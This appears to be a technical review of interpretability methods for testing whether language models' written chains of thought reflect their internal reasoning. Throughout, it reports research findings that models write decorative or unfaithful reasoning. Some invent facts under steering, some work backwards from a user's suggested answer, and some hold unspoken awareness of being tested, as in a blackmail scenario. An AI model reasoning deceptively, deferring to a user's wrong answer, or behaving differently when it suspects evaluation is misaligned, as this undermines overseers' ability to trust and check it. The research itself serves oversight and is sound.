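R1's written reasoning kept pace with its internal reasoning on the hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between the two shrank by only about half, so written reasoning can lag behind internal reasoning even on hard questions.

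One easy question was what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 had written any reasoning, the probe gave option B a probability above 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In 215 of 522 answers to easy questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% would have cut its token use on these questions by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy.

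Some of R1's text seems to reflect real uncertainty. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 4.5% of steps when the probe's confidence was lower, but in only 2.0% when it stayed high throughout. Within a single answer, though, these remarks didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence, so a particular "wait" can't be taken as the moment when the model changed course.

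"Theater" is a strong word for these results. The monitor detects an answer only once the text commits to one, so it would also detect the answer late in a chain of thought that accurately reported a review of four options. The experiment shows that on easy questions R1 often represented its answer early without stating it, but it doesn't show that the reasons R1 gave were wrong or that the early answer caused the final one.

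Earlier experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, tested that causal link. Researchers trained probes on the last token before the chain of thought, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. For three of the four, the probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. The exception was logical deduction, where the model presumably had more to work out. The researchers then added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model wrote, pushing it towards the wrong answer:

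x ← x + αw

Steering with a larger α changed more answers. GPT-4 sorted 69 of the steered responses to questions about sport. In 34, the steered model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In 31, it invented facts to support its conclusion. For example, it accepted the sentence "De'Aaron Fox scored a bicycle kick" on the grounds that bicycle kicks are common in basketball.

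This suggests that an early answer can shape the reasons as well as the conclusion. But forcing the answer may also have changed what the model represented about basketball, in which case the text would accurately report what the model represented, even though it was false. The researchers think this is unlikely because the false facts fitted the forced answer so closely.

### From activations to single words

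A probe answers only the question a researcher trained it on, so it can't reveal an influence nobody suspected. The logit lens needs neither training nor a question. It treats the residual stream at a middle layer, h, as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector. W and softmax are the model's usual last steps, where W produces the token scores and softmax turns them into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The list makes sense in late layers, but earlier layers represent concepts in different directions, so the lens often produces gibberish there.

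In July 2026, Anthropic published a correction for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

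Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The averaging separates a concept's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one prompt. In a question about legs, an activation for "spider" pushes the model towards "8". Over many unrelated prompts, its most consistent effect is to make the word "spider" more likely, so the lens shows "spider". The tuned lens, an older method trained to predict the model's output from each layer, tends to show "8" instead.

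The main tests used questions with an unstated intermediate step. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

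Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model computed the answer from the middle step, and that the swap did not work merely because the direction for "ant" already contained some "6". The intermediate results of longer calculations also appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 several layers later, and finally 49. If a model explained afterwards that it had added, doubled and added again, these readings would be good evidence that it had.

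The same work shows that a model may not be using information that can be read from its internal state. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally visible in the lens during both tasks, but only the answer to the author question depended on it.

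The lens can also miss information that the model uses. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right width, so it must keep track of line length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, though they did when Claude was asked for the count. So an expert who doesn't find the planted 32 in the lens can't conclude that the model ignored it.

Another experiment compared the lens with probe directions for the unspoken step. The part of each probe direction that the lens could express accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping that part changed 61% of answers. Swapping the rest changed 28%. Most of what these probes picked up therefore had relatively little effect on the answer.

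### The limits of a one-word readout

The lens can only show concepts that match a single token. It might show "spider", but no token means "copied from the line in the prompt", the claim at issue in the triangle case. The lens is also less reliable for numbers. Swapping small number words rarely changed the model's answer as predicted, either because the model computes with them outside the part the lens can read or because it represents them in other directions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to read out longer phrases. The method completes candidate phrases using the source text and a clue to the first token, then scores them against the activation.

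In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the token the model is about to write, so a 32 there would not show where the number came from. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also finds, through mathematical analysis, that the lens reflects words the model is likely to produce soon. If a word appears in the lens shortly before it appears in the chain of thought, the expert may only be seeing the model prepare its next sentence.

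Anthropic attributes the results to what it calls the J-space, a small set of concepts that the model can report and reason with. A word's rank in the lens is a poor guide to whether it belongs to this set at a given moment. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.24 between the two.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. He considers it strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. But he thinks the lens only approximates that memory and will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. He finds the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for confirming them.

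Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. Their results mostly matched the originals. But on some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, which weakens the evidence that the model used the middle step to reach the answer. They also found that after ambiguous lines, such as one that could be prose or verse, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean?" Suppressing the directions for those tokens made the model worse at recognising the context. Nanda calls this finding preliminary, but it suggests that a lens can sometimes show what a model is doing as well as what it is representing.

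### Descriptions in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce paragraphs instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation h and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description z and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average rebuilding error:

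error = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match. Before this stage, both copies train on summaries of text written by Claude, because the verbaliser otherwise produces nonsense.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

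variance explained = 1 − error ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 at reconstructing activations, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The descriptions therefore miss 20% to 40% of the variation, which could easily include a faint trace of a planted line.

The score also doesn't measure whether the words are true, because training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor. The two copies could develop a code that only they can read. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

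The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

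### False statements and signs of reliability

The descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open-weight models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell".

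These percentages probably overstate the problem for an expert making the comparison, because a correct statement about something the model inferred but did not say would also count as unsupported. The descriptions are also informative, since a judge who saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in new training runs on three open-weight models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that rewarding true claims directly works better. Using this reward in a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague.

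Fraser-Taliente and colleagues identify three signs that a statement is more likely to be true:

- It describes a general theme, such as Korean history, and not a specific name or quotation.
- It recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.
- Deleting it makes the reconstruction worse, although this sign is too noisy to settle a single claim.

The researchers derived these signs from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Applying the signs to claims about the model's reasoning assumes that they also hold there.

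Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a description of a model's activations can reveal that a hint changed its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 questions in a row, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to work out from an autoencoder's description of the activations whether the square had influenced the answer. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the improvements to the autoencoder meaningfully raised it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even an accurate description of an activation could not establish by itself that a hint changed the answer.

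In another test, released autoencoders described the internal states of models answering competition mathematics problems without written working. The descriptions sometimes mentioned a sensible method or an intermediate value, but rarely a coherent line of reasoning. When asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma 3 27B answered 20. The description gave the standard formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the answer, but no intermediate steps. The model may have used the formula to calculate the answer, or it may have memorised both. The verbaliser could also have guessed the problem and answer, then filled in a plausible method, which is the same fault the expert is looking for in the chain of thought.

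### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A natural language autoencoder translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations in the blackmail scenario into text. Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a scenario as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied factors that should affect this and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions changed too. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test.

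The first comparison was between tests and ordinary use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test.

Second, they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.

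Third, they had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results make it likely that the descriptions track something real, but the percentages mean little on their own. If each of 50 descriptions per response had a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of responses would count as aware. The low rate for ordinary coding suggests that such mistakes are much rarer, but the percentage of responses counted as aware would still depend on how many tokens the researchers read. On the blackmail test, this percentage was also lower than the rate at which the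 model wrote that it might be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing conditions.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the manipulations show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That state could be recognition of being tested or a response to exam-like wording, which the realism edits would also reduce. Even if the model recognised the blackmail scenario as a test, it might have declined for the ethical reasons it gave.

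### Asking questions about activations

An autoencoder's output may omit what an expert wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracles were trained on about a million examples, including yes-or-no classifications, predictions of the neighbouring text and questions about hidden instructions. They could recover some information that researchers had trained other models to conceal.

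The drawback is that the question suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the model copied the planted total might answer yes because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder gets no such cue, so a mention of the planted line in its output would be stronger evidence.

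An oracle can also be right without having learned anything about the model's reasoning. Activations contain enough information to reconstruct much of the nearby text, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can answer from that text alone. In the triangle case, it might recover the lengths of the sides, add them up itself and report that the model was thinking of 30. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text did as well as such methods, or better, on the standard tests for them. To rule this out, an expert should ask the same question of a model that sees the transcript but no activations. If it gives the same answer, the oracle's answer adds nothing to what can be inferred from the transcript.

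Autoencoders passed a test of this kind in one respect. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, historical period or native language, using either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. The model was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. The descriptions seem to reveal information that the model holds but can't report, although the verbaliser that writes them is itself a language model and could have inferred some of it.

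### Models that report on themselves

Models can sometimes describe their own activations when asked. In one of Anthropic's Jacobian lens experiments, the researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens direction for "lightning" to the activations of the user's message, Claude reported lightning, and it also named most of the other concepts they tried. Claude didn't write the word in its reply before reporting the thought, so the injection hadn't simply made the word more likely everywhere.

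The same set-up shows how such a report can mislead. The researchers implanted nothing but started Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the prompt. The word reflected something in the activations, but the claim that someone had put it there was false. Claude also had access to only a small part of its activations. The lens could express about 6% to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation, and Claude rarely reported the concept when the researchers injected only the rest.

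Training can make self-reports much more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result. The copy's predictions were exactly right on 83.4% of new questions, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 58.1%. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, though a copy of Qwen may just be better at guessing how Qwen would answer.

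The training covered only one, very obvious kind of hint, so it's unclear how well the skill would carry over to a planted calculation or a remark in an email. Li and colleagues say such reports must always be validated with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases. Their explainer's reports are at least easy to check. If the explainer reports that the model would have written 30 without the planted line, the expert can delete the line and run the model again.

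## Testing whether a stated step caused the answer

Deleting the planted line from the triangle prompt and running the model again shows whether the line mattered. It doesn't show how the line led to the answer of 32, or whether the three sides also contributed. Finding that out requires changing something between the prompt and the answer, either a written step or the activations, and leaving everything else alone.

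### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the network, such as an attention head, to see how the answer changes. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Attention masking, covered earlier, removes the contribution of a single connection. Ablation and masking can both put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and that alone may cause a wrong answer. Mean ablation is a milder change than zero ablation but still carries this risk.

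The interchange described earlier is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. For the triangle, the expert writes two prompts that differ only in the planted total, which is 32 in one and 34 in the other. Both are followed by the same written steps, up to the last equals sign. The expert then:

1. runs the model on the 32 prompt and saves the activations
2. runs it on the 34 prompt
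3. runs it on the 34 prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one
4. compares the scores that the model gives to 32 and 34 as the next token in all three runs.

Suppose the score for 32 minus the score for 34 is 5 in the first run, −3 in the second and 3 in the patched run. Then

share restored = (patched − second) ÷ (first − second) = (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3) = 75%

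Patching this activation alone therefore restores three quarters of the planted total's effect. If the model had ignored the planted total and added the sides, the first two runs would have given nearly the same scores, leaving no effect to restore.

Repeating the patch at other layers and positions shows the route the information takes through the model. The patch should work at the position of the planted number in early layers and at the equals sign in late layers. The layer where this changes is roughly where attention moved the information. The shares of the effect restored at different places don't have to add up to 100%, because two points on the same route can each restore most of it.

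Patching an activation from the 32 run into the 34 run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the effect, while patching in the other direction tests whether the effect depends on it. The two tests can give different results when a network holds the same information in several places.

Other parts of a network can also compensate for damage. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers disabled some attention heads and found that "backup" heads took over. An ablation that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the part was idle. Patching can cause the opposite error by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can reduce the risk of overlooking a part that has a backup by ablating all the suspected routes together, and can check for general damage by ablating random parts of the same size.

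### Patching along a whole chain of thought

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of tokens, so patching one position may miss most of it. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patched from every token in turn. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 simple word problems, each with two prompts. One prompt included an example with step-by-step reasoning, and the other an example with only the answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is", which provided a matching position in each run. They copied each attention head's output at each token of the chain of thought into the run without reasoning, just after that phrase. They then used the formula above to measure how much of the correct answer's lead over the best alternative each patch restored.

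Patching any single head made no meaningful difference. The researchers then chose the three most influential heads for each part of speech, such as verbs and numbers, and patched them all together. This moved the output much closer to that of the run with reasoning. Activations from a different problem's chain of thought helped less, and random ones didn't help, so part of what the heads carried was specific to the problem.

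When the researchers ablated the chosen heads by setting them to zero, accuracy with reasoning on 32 problems fell from 65.63% (21 correct) to 0%. Ablating random heads reduced it to 37.50% (12 correct). But ablating heads chosen for their response to random activations reduced it to 12.50%, so some of the damage may come from disabling generally sensitive heads. The model also needed the chosen heads for other things. Without them, its accuracy on bare sums fell from 34.38% to 9.38%, and some answers failed because it lost the phrase "The answer is" or confused the problem with the example.

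The method is slow. Each token took 29.58 seconds on one graphics card in a model with only half a billion parameters, so a 300-token chain of thought would take about two and a half hours. With a large model, an expert would have to pick a few positions in advance.

### Changing one written step

Editing the text is much cheaper, and an expert can do it with output probabilities alone. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, make small random changes to the numbers in a step, add "The final result is", and measure how the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

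necessity = p(step intact) − p(step altered), with earlier steps intact

sufficiency = p(step intact) − p(step altered), with earlier steps altered

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are also altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The first comparison alone would have made the step look useless, because the earlier steps already supported the answer.

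The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, after the researchers altered the earlier numbers, the model rechecked its work correctly but still gave the wrong answer.

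Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened chains of thought. On MATH, its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488 and its accuracy stayed at 88%. That is a one-third reduction, so the 66% in the paper's abstract seems to be the share of tokens that remained.

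"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps, because the test measures the model's answer immediately after the step, when an early step may have had no chance to contribute. For example, working out the hypotenuse might barely change the model's guess at the perimeter, even though the later addition uses that length. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The removal test doesn't show whether an early step contributed, because the later steps that remain already contain its result.

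The researchers also looked for a difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of step. They subtracted the average activation of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones, then added the resulting direction to the activations at steps containing an error that the model had ignored. In a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, this turned 55.0% of correct answers on one set of competition problems into wrong ones, compared with 4.0% for a random direction of the same length. The model's activations therefore partly determine whether it uses a written step. The evidence that the opposite direction makes models ignore a step is weaker. Adding that direction corrected 91.2% of one model's wrong answers on another set of problems, but a random direction corrected 76.5%.

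### Does the effect of a step fade along the chain?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also falsify one step at a time, for instance by changing "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". They then delete everything after it and measure the correct answer's lead over the best alternative:

confidence lost = (lead with full text − lead with altered text) ÷ |lead with full text| × 100

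If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the model has lost 75% of its confidence. If it rises to 6, the result is −50%, which means the model has become more confident in the right answer after reading a false step. The researchers tested three models on 100 examples of each task. The table gives the results for invented logic puzzles and for GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Model | Accuracy on logic puzzles | Confidence lost, logic puzzles | Confidence lost, GSM8K |
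|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 20.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | −52.5% | 61.5% |

Gemma got almost every logic puzzle right, but its written reasoning seems to have lowered its confidence. Someone who saw only its accuracy and tidy steps would have assumed the steps were helping. For arithmetic, it relied heavily on its written reasoning, so a finding about one kind of task may not apply to another.

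The paper's results vary too much to support its main claim that the influence of a step peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then declines. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the peak came between 63% and 100% of the way through, and only three peaks fell in the claimed range. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, the peak came at the last step, so no decline could follow. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they delete the later steps, a small effect could mean either that the model ignored the altered step or that the steps before it were already enough.

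### When the test changes the mechanism

All these experiments assume that a model treats an altered step as it would have treated the original. Kang and colleagues at Brown University tested this assumption on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote 256 chains of thought for adding three-digit numbers, all in the same format. For 111 + 435, the chain of thought is 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They changed the start of the second sum to "611 + 30 =" and checked whether the model wrote 641, which follows from the altered number, or 541.

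Across five such steps, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it just had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it gave the original answer about half the time. Taken at face value, these results suggest that much of the text did not affect the calculation.

But the model often corrected the error when the researchers let it continue writing. They labelled 60 of the continuations. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In another 10.0%, it added a strange step to get back to the right total, such as "252 + 500 − 325" in a problem about 252 + 175. In 13.3%, it gave the right answer without explaining why it no longer followed its working. In only 3.3% did it follow the error to a wrong answer.

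In the most revealing experiment, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other sums with no altered steps, then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed the altered step. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not constrained. To check that the forcing itself wasn't responsible, they repeated the experiment with attention patterns recorded from altered sums, and the rate was 14.7%.

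The model had apparently shifted its attention away from a number that showed signs of being wrong. On an ordinary run, it may well have used that number. The results of patching at different depths fit this explanation. The model mostly followed the altered number when the researchers inserted it between layers 5 and 19. Inserting it earlier may have given the model time to detect the problem, and by later layers the answer may already have been settled.

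This problem seriously affects the share of decorative steps that Zhao, Sun and colleagues report, because they also make small changes to numbers and look for an effect on the answer. If a model spots the wrong number and works around it, a useful step will look decorative. The true share could be much lower, though nobody has measured how often their models noticed the changes. The Brown experiment covers only simple addition, which the model can probably do without writing anything. On a harder problem, it might need the written steps to reach the answer.

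Using alterations that don't look like mistakes can reduce the problem. In the triangle case, changing 13 to 10 in the last step contradicts the calculation just above it. Swapping in activations from a complete run on a different triangle avoids the contradiction in the text, but the model may still detect a mismatch between the patched value and the rest of its activations. Repeating the test with the original attention patterns held fixed would show whether the result depends on the model reacting to that mismatch.

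### Sparse autoencoders

Patching an entire activation changes everything it represents. The residual stream at the equals sign might hold the planted total, the lengths of the sides and the fact that the text is about geometry, all in the same few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder separates such a mixture into features, each meant to stand for one recognisable concept. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation r from a much longer list of numbers a, nearly all of which are zero:

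a = σ(W₁r + b₁)

r̂ = W₂a + b₂

training error = ‖r − r̂‖² + λ × (sum of a)

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and λ controls how strongly training discourages active features. Each entry in a is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, with around 105 active at a time. A person or another model names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name can be wrong. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the activation perfectly.

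Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched features instead of whole activations. They gave two older models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, GSM8K problems either alone or after three worked examples. Copying 20 features from the run with examples into the run without them usually made the correct answer more likely in the larger model, but often made it less likely in the smaller one. In one setting, copying two features raised the larger model's log-probability for the correct answer by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25.

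The experiment is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched only layer 2, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Their result therefore concerns the effect of worked examples in the prompt, not of any step in a chain of thought. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so a feature in one may not represent the same concept as the feature with the same number in the other. Patching randomly chosen features often worked better than patching those that differed most between the runs. The researchers take this to mean that the useful information is widely spread, but mismatched features could also have contributed.

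In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch by using the same autoencoder for both runs. The model answers a question directly in one run and reads its own chain of thought before answering in the other. The researchers find the features that are active at the answer in both runs, remove them from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using only questions where the two answers agreed.

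Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of random ones. But the amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor guide to the size of the effect. When the overlap was above the median, the fall in probability was also above the median 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Finding the same concepts active in two runs is therefore weak evidence that those concepts matter. The effect also varied by layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a test at a single layer could easily mislead.

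A large fall in probability doesn't show that a chain of thought is faithful, though Wang and colleagues treat it as evidence that it is. If a model settled on an answer immediately and then wrote a justification, the concepts behind the answer would probably be active in both runs, and removing them would lower the probability even though the written steps had no effect on the answer. The experiment is better evidence that some of the features the answer depends on never appear in the text, which the researchers also argue.

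### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what the network represents at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. A transcoder comes closer to showing this because it learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a long list of features that are mostly zero. The expert can replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder and trace the calculation from one set of features to the next.

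The result is an attribution graph, which is drawn for one particular output. Its nodes are the tokens in the text, the active features and the possible next tokens. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the strength of a link from a source s to a target t as

link = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

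If a feature for the planted total has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards the token 32, it adds 1.5 to that token's score. The full graph can have very many links, so researchers keep only the most influential ones. In the triangle case, if most of the influence on the output came through a path from the planted 32, that would be evidence that the model copied the answer. Paths from 5, 12 and 13 that meet in features for a sum would be evidence that it did the stated addition.

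Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the 36 + 59 case described earlier, the path that worked with rough sizes estimated the total at about 92. A parallel path computed the total's last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Combined, they gave 95. The model presumably learned its explanation about carrying the 1 from people's descriptions of arithmetic, but it developed its own method during training without anyone describing it.

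Another case is more like the planted total. The researchers asked the model for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the answer was 4. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3. The attribution graph indicated that the model had worked in the reverse order of its written steps, starting from the user's 4 and its own planned multiplication by 5 to get the cosine it needed, 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

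The text alone could not have shown that the model worked backwards from the user's answer, because a model that had guessed 0.8 would have written the same lines. Without the hint, the model did seem to guess, since the researchers found no sign of the calculation it claimed to have made. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, they found features for the intermediate step it described. An expert could test the backwards calculation by changing the user's answer to 3. The model should then write that the cosine is 0.6.

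The weakness of these graphs is that they describe a substitute for the model, in which transcoders imperfectly reproduce the feed-forward layers. Anthropic's method adds correction terms so that the substitute gives the same output as the original on the prompt being studied, but these terms have no interpretation, and the substitute can still reach that output in a different way. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show that information came from the planted line but not why the model attended to it. Each path is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by suppressing the feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

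The other obstacle is the amount of work. Anthropic's researchers reported useful insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they needed several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. An expert checking a long chain of thought would need a new graph for every token they wanted to explain.

### Sorting graphs automatically

Two groups have tried to replace those hours of reading with a trained classifier. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) present a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification. They trained a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They reduced each graph to statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of the most influential ones and how densely the features were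 linked. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

The table gives the chance that the method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many correct steps the method wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | Circuit-based Reasoning Verification | Best other method | Correct steps flagged |
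|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.47% | 76.45% | 37.09% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 75.87% | 58.81% | 79.17% |
| GSM8K word problems | 70.17% | 62.55% | 79.61% |

The other methods include probes and measures of the model's confidence, so the graphs contain extra information. But the false alarms make the method impractical outside arithmetic. In the logic task, only 0.2% of steps were wrong, so for every 1,000 steps the expert would have to look through roughly 790 correct ones to find about two errors. The classifier also doesn't transfer well. When the researchers trained it on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K, it scored 57.04%, below the best of the simpler methods. Training it on all three tasks together brought the GSM8K score back to 70.62%.

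The graphs can help explain errors that the classifier flags. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the correct answer, 147. This intervention tested whether the feature caused the error, though the researchers did the analysis on the version of the model with transcoders.

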